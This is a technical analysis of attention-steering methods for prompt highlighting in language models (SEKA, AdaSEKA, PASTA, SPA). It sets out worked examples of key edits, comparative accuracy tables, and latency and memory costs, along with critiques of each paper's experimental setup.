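*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* describes the strongest directions as a "relevance subspace". That may be too specific, because $\Omega^+$ doesn't compare relevant with irrelevant text. The same word has similar keys in the neutral and positive prompts, so the strongest directions may just be those along which keys have large components. The negative prompts could supply that comparison, but after tuning, $g^-$ was zero in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task. In those cases, the negative prompts affected only the choice of heads.

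### Stretching a key in two dimensions

Suppose a marked token has the key (2, 1), an unmarked token has the key (1, 1), and SEKA has learned only the horizontal direction. Doubling the marked token's key along that direction gives (4, 1). The table shows the marked token's score and attention weight for three queries, leaving out the division by $\sqrt d$.

| Query | Score before | Score after | Weight before | Weight after |
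|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −3 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The stretch helps with the query that points the same way, does nothing for the one at a right angle, and lowers the weight for the one that points partly the opposite way. If SEKA uses only the positive directions, the score changes by

$$\Delta_{ij} = \frac{g^+}{2} \cdot \frac{q_i \cdot P^+ k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

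A positive gain therefore doesn't guarantee more attention. For Gemma-3-12B on the pronoun task, the tuned gain was −0.5, which shrinks the keys along the learned directions by a quarter. That might raise attention for queries like (−1, 1), or the model might have done better with less attention to the marked instruction. The accuracy scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

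### Choosing heads and combining directions

SEKA steers a head only if the answer's keys differ enough between positive and negative prompts. For each head, it averages the distance between the two keys over all the answers and compares the average with a threshold. The largest distances were in the middle and later layers. Small changes to the threshold greatly affect how many heads it steers. For Qwen3-8B, raising the threshold from 0.16 to 0.18 cut the number from 58 to 31.

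Standard SEKA has four settings to tune for each task, two of them gains. An adaptive version, AdaSEKA, has two. It learns separate directions from four datasets: the synthetic questions, replaced facts, biographies and HotpotQA. For each new prompt, it compares the last token's query $q$ with the five strongest directions $u_{m,k}$ of each dataset $m$:

$$c_m = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (q \cdot u_{m,k})\,\sigma_{m,k}, \qquad \alpha_m = \frac{c_m}{\max_n |c_n|}$$

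where $\sigma_{m,k}$ is the strength of a direction. Alignments of 6 and −3, for example, become coefficients of 1 and −0.5. AdaSEKA adds up the datasets' projection matrices with these coefficients, then uses the result to edit the marked keys. It does this separately in every selected head.

A weakness of the formula is that its coefficients depend partly on an arbitrary choice of sign. A singular value decomposition can return either $u$ or $-u$, because both describe the same line. The projection is the same either way, but $q \cdot u$ changes sign. Tuning the overall gain can partly compensate for this, which may be why AdaSEKA's best gain for Gemma-3-12B on replaced facts was −5.0, compared with 3.0 for the three Qwen3 models.

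### Changing the output scores instead

Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, change the model's final scores for the next token rather than its attention. They had found that code models give less attention to the user's prompt as they write more code. In one of their examples, CodeLlama overlooked the word "uppercase" when asked to count uppercase vowels.

Their method, SPA, runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which a neutral placeholder replaces the marked text. If $f$ and $f_{\text{mask}}$ are the two sets of logits, the new logits are

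$$f' = \omega f + (1-\omega) f_{\text{mask}}$$

With the recommended $\omega$ of 1.25, a token whose logit is 4 in the original run and 2 in the masked run rises to 4.5. It overtakes a token whose logit is 4.2 in both runs, since that logit stays at 4.2. The method doesn't need access to attention, so it works with any attention implementation. Prompt Highlighter had already combined two runs in the same way in 2023.

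SPA raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's success rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, from 75.6% to 88.5%, the largest gain across six models and six benchmarks. But in the main experiments, Tian and Zhang applied SPA only when the model's first program failed the benchmark's tests. This gave the model a second attempt at those tasks and kept SPA from breaking programs that already worked. When they didn't use the tests this way, the average gain on HumanEval was 4.7 points, compared with about 7.4 in the main results.

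Marking only the words that programmers considered important raised HumanEval scores by an average of 3.66 points, less than the 5.48 points gained by marking the whole natural-language description.

### Accuracy

The table gives each method's average score, in percent, over the five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the SEKA paper. PASTA's scores use the best choice of heads for each task.

| Method | Replaced facts | Occupations | Pronouns |
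|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 44.4 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| Asterisks | 53.1 | 87.7 | 85.5 |
| PASTA | 82.7 | 88.3 | 84.3 |
| SPA | 81.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 |
| SEKA | 98.8 | 91.1 | 94.3 |
| AdaSEKA | 97.6 | 91.1 | 96.9 |
| SEKA with random directions | 87.1 | 87.9 | 77.1 |
| SEKA with random directions, no choice of heads | 86.4 | 80.6 | 63.7 |

SEKA's advantage is clearest for replaced facts, where it scored at least 98% on every model. Most of the gain on pronouns comes from Gemma-3-4B, which rose from 41.3% to 81.5% with SEKA and 93.8% with AdaSEKA. The Qwen3 models already scored above 93% and gained about two points at most. PASTA and asterisks each beat SEKA in three of the 15 comparisons.

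Random directions worked surprisingly well for replaced facts. On average, a random projection of the key keeps a fixed fraction of $q \cdot k$, so adding that projection to the key makes positive scores larger, whatever the direction represents. Gemma-3-12B still did much better with learned directions, scoring 98.9% on replaced facts against 63.1% with random ones. Choosing heads mattered most for pronouns. On Qwen3-14B, however, steering every head with random directions did better on replaced facts than steering the selected ones (95.3% against 86.3%).

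The experimental setup favored SEKA and AdaSEKA, so these results are less certain for a new task. SEKA's settings came from validation examples of each task, and AdaSEKA learned some of its directions from the training data for replaced facts and biographies. SPA's poor score on occupations may partly reflect its strength setting, since Tian and Zhang found that too high a strength lowers performance.

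SEKA also changed how well models used long inputs. On the 30-passage prompts, steering towards roughly passages 5 to 25 made models more accurate when the answer was in the middle than when it was at either end. With weaker steering in 41 to 48 heads of Qwen3-8B, accuracy became fairly even across positions. Steering towards all the passages sometimes lowered accuracy in the middle, so the user has to know which part of the text the model is likely to neglect.

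### Latency and memory

The SEKA researchers measured the overhead on 100 of these long prompts with Qwen3-8B on a single GPU. The memory figures are for one prompt and for a batch of ten.

| Method | Seconds per prompt | Memory, one prompt (GB) | Memory, ten prompts (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.55 | 16.72 | 27.63 |
| PASTA | 1.58 | not reported | 50.75 |
| SPA | 5.87 | 17.71 | no batch support |
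| SEKA | 0.58 | 16.75 | 27.66 |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 | 18.23 | 43.22 |

SEKA added almost no time or memory, even when it steered 175 of the model's 288 sets of keys. AdaSEKA was also much faster than PASTA, but it added 15.6 GB of memory for a batch of ten, about two thirds of what PASTA added.

Tian and Zhang had instead found SPA faster than PASTA, at 9.8 seconds per coding task compared with 48.8. Their figure for PASTA includes a share of the time spent searching for heads, and SPA ran the model a second time only after a failed test. The SEKA comparison used long prompts and an SPA program that couldn't process several at once. Neither result shows SPA's basic running time. Running the model twice should take about twice as long as running it once, or less if both runs happen at the same time, which uses more memory.

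### What a key edit gives up

PASTA multiplies a span's odds by a factor that the user sets. After a key edit, the new odds depend on the query and on every marked key:

$$\frac{m'_i}{1-m'_i} = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} a_{ij}\,e^{\Delta_{ij}}}{1-m_i}$$

Suppose two marked words have attention weights of 0.06 and 0.04, and editing the keys raises the first word's score by 2 and lowers the second's by 1. Their combined weight rises from 0.10 to 0.34, but the second word's weight falls to 0.01. If that word is "not", the model may follow the instruction less faithfully even though it attends more to the instruction as a whole.

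The Qwen3 models also share each set of keys between several heads, so editing one set changes the attention scores in all of those heads. By contrast, a bias in FlexAttention can apply to a single head.

Fast code could still set the mass exactly. A program could run attention once over the marked tokens and once over the rest, and get the average values $\bar v_G$ and $\bar v_R$. FlexAttention can also return the logarithm of each softmax total, $L_G$ and $L_R$, which gives the span's original mass:

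$$m = \frac{e^{L_G}}{e^{L_G}+e^{L_R}}, \qquad o' = m'\,\bar v_G + (1-m')\,\bar v_R$$

The user can then choose any $m'$, including one that depends on $m$, as in SpotLight. Together, the two runs compare the same query-key pairs as one ordinary run.

Exact control doesn't guarantee better answers. In the SEKA paper, applying PASTA's edit to the heads SEKA chooses gave averages of 71.8% for replaced facts, 85.5% for occupations and 67.3% for pronouns, all well below SEKA's. SEKA's changes to individual scores may be useful in themselves, though a fairer test would tune the number of heads and the strength of a plain bias as carefully as SEKA's settings.
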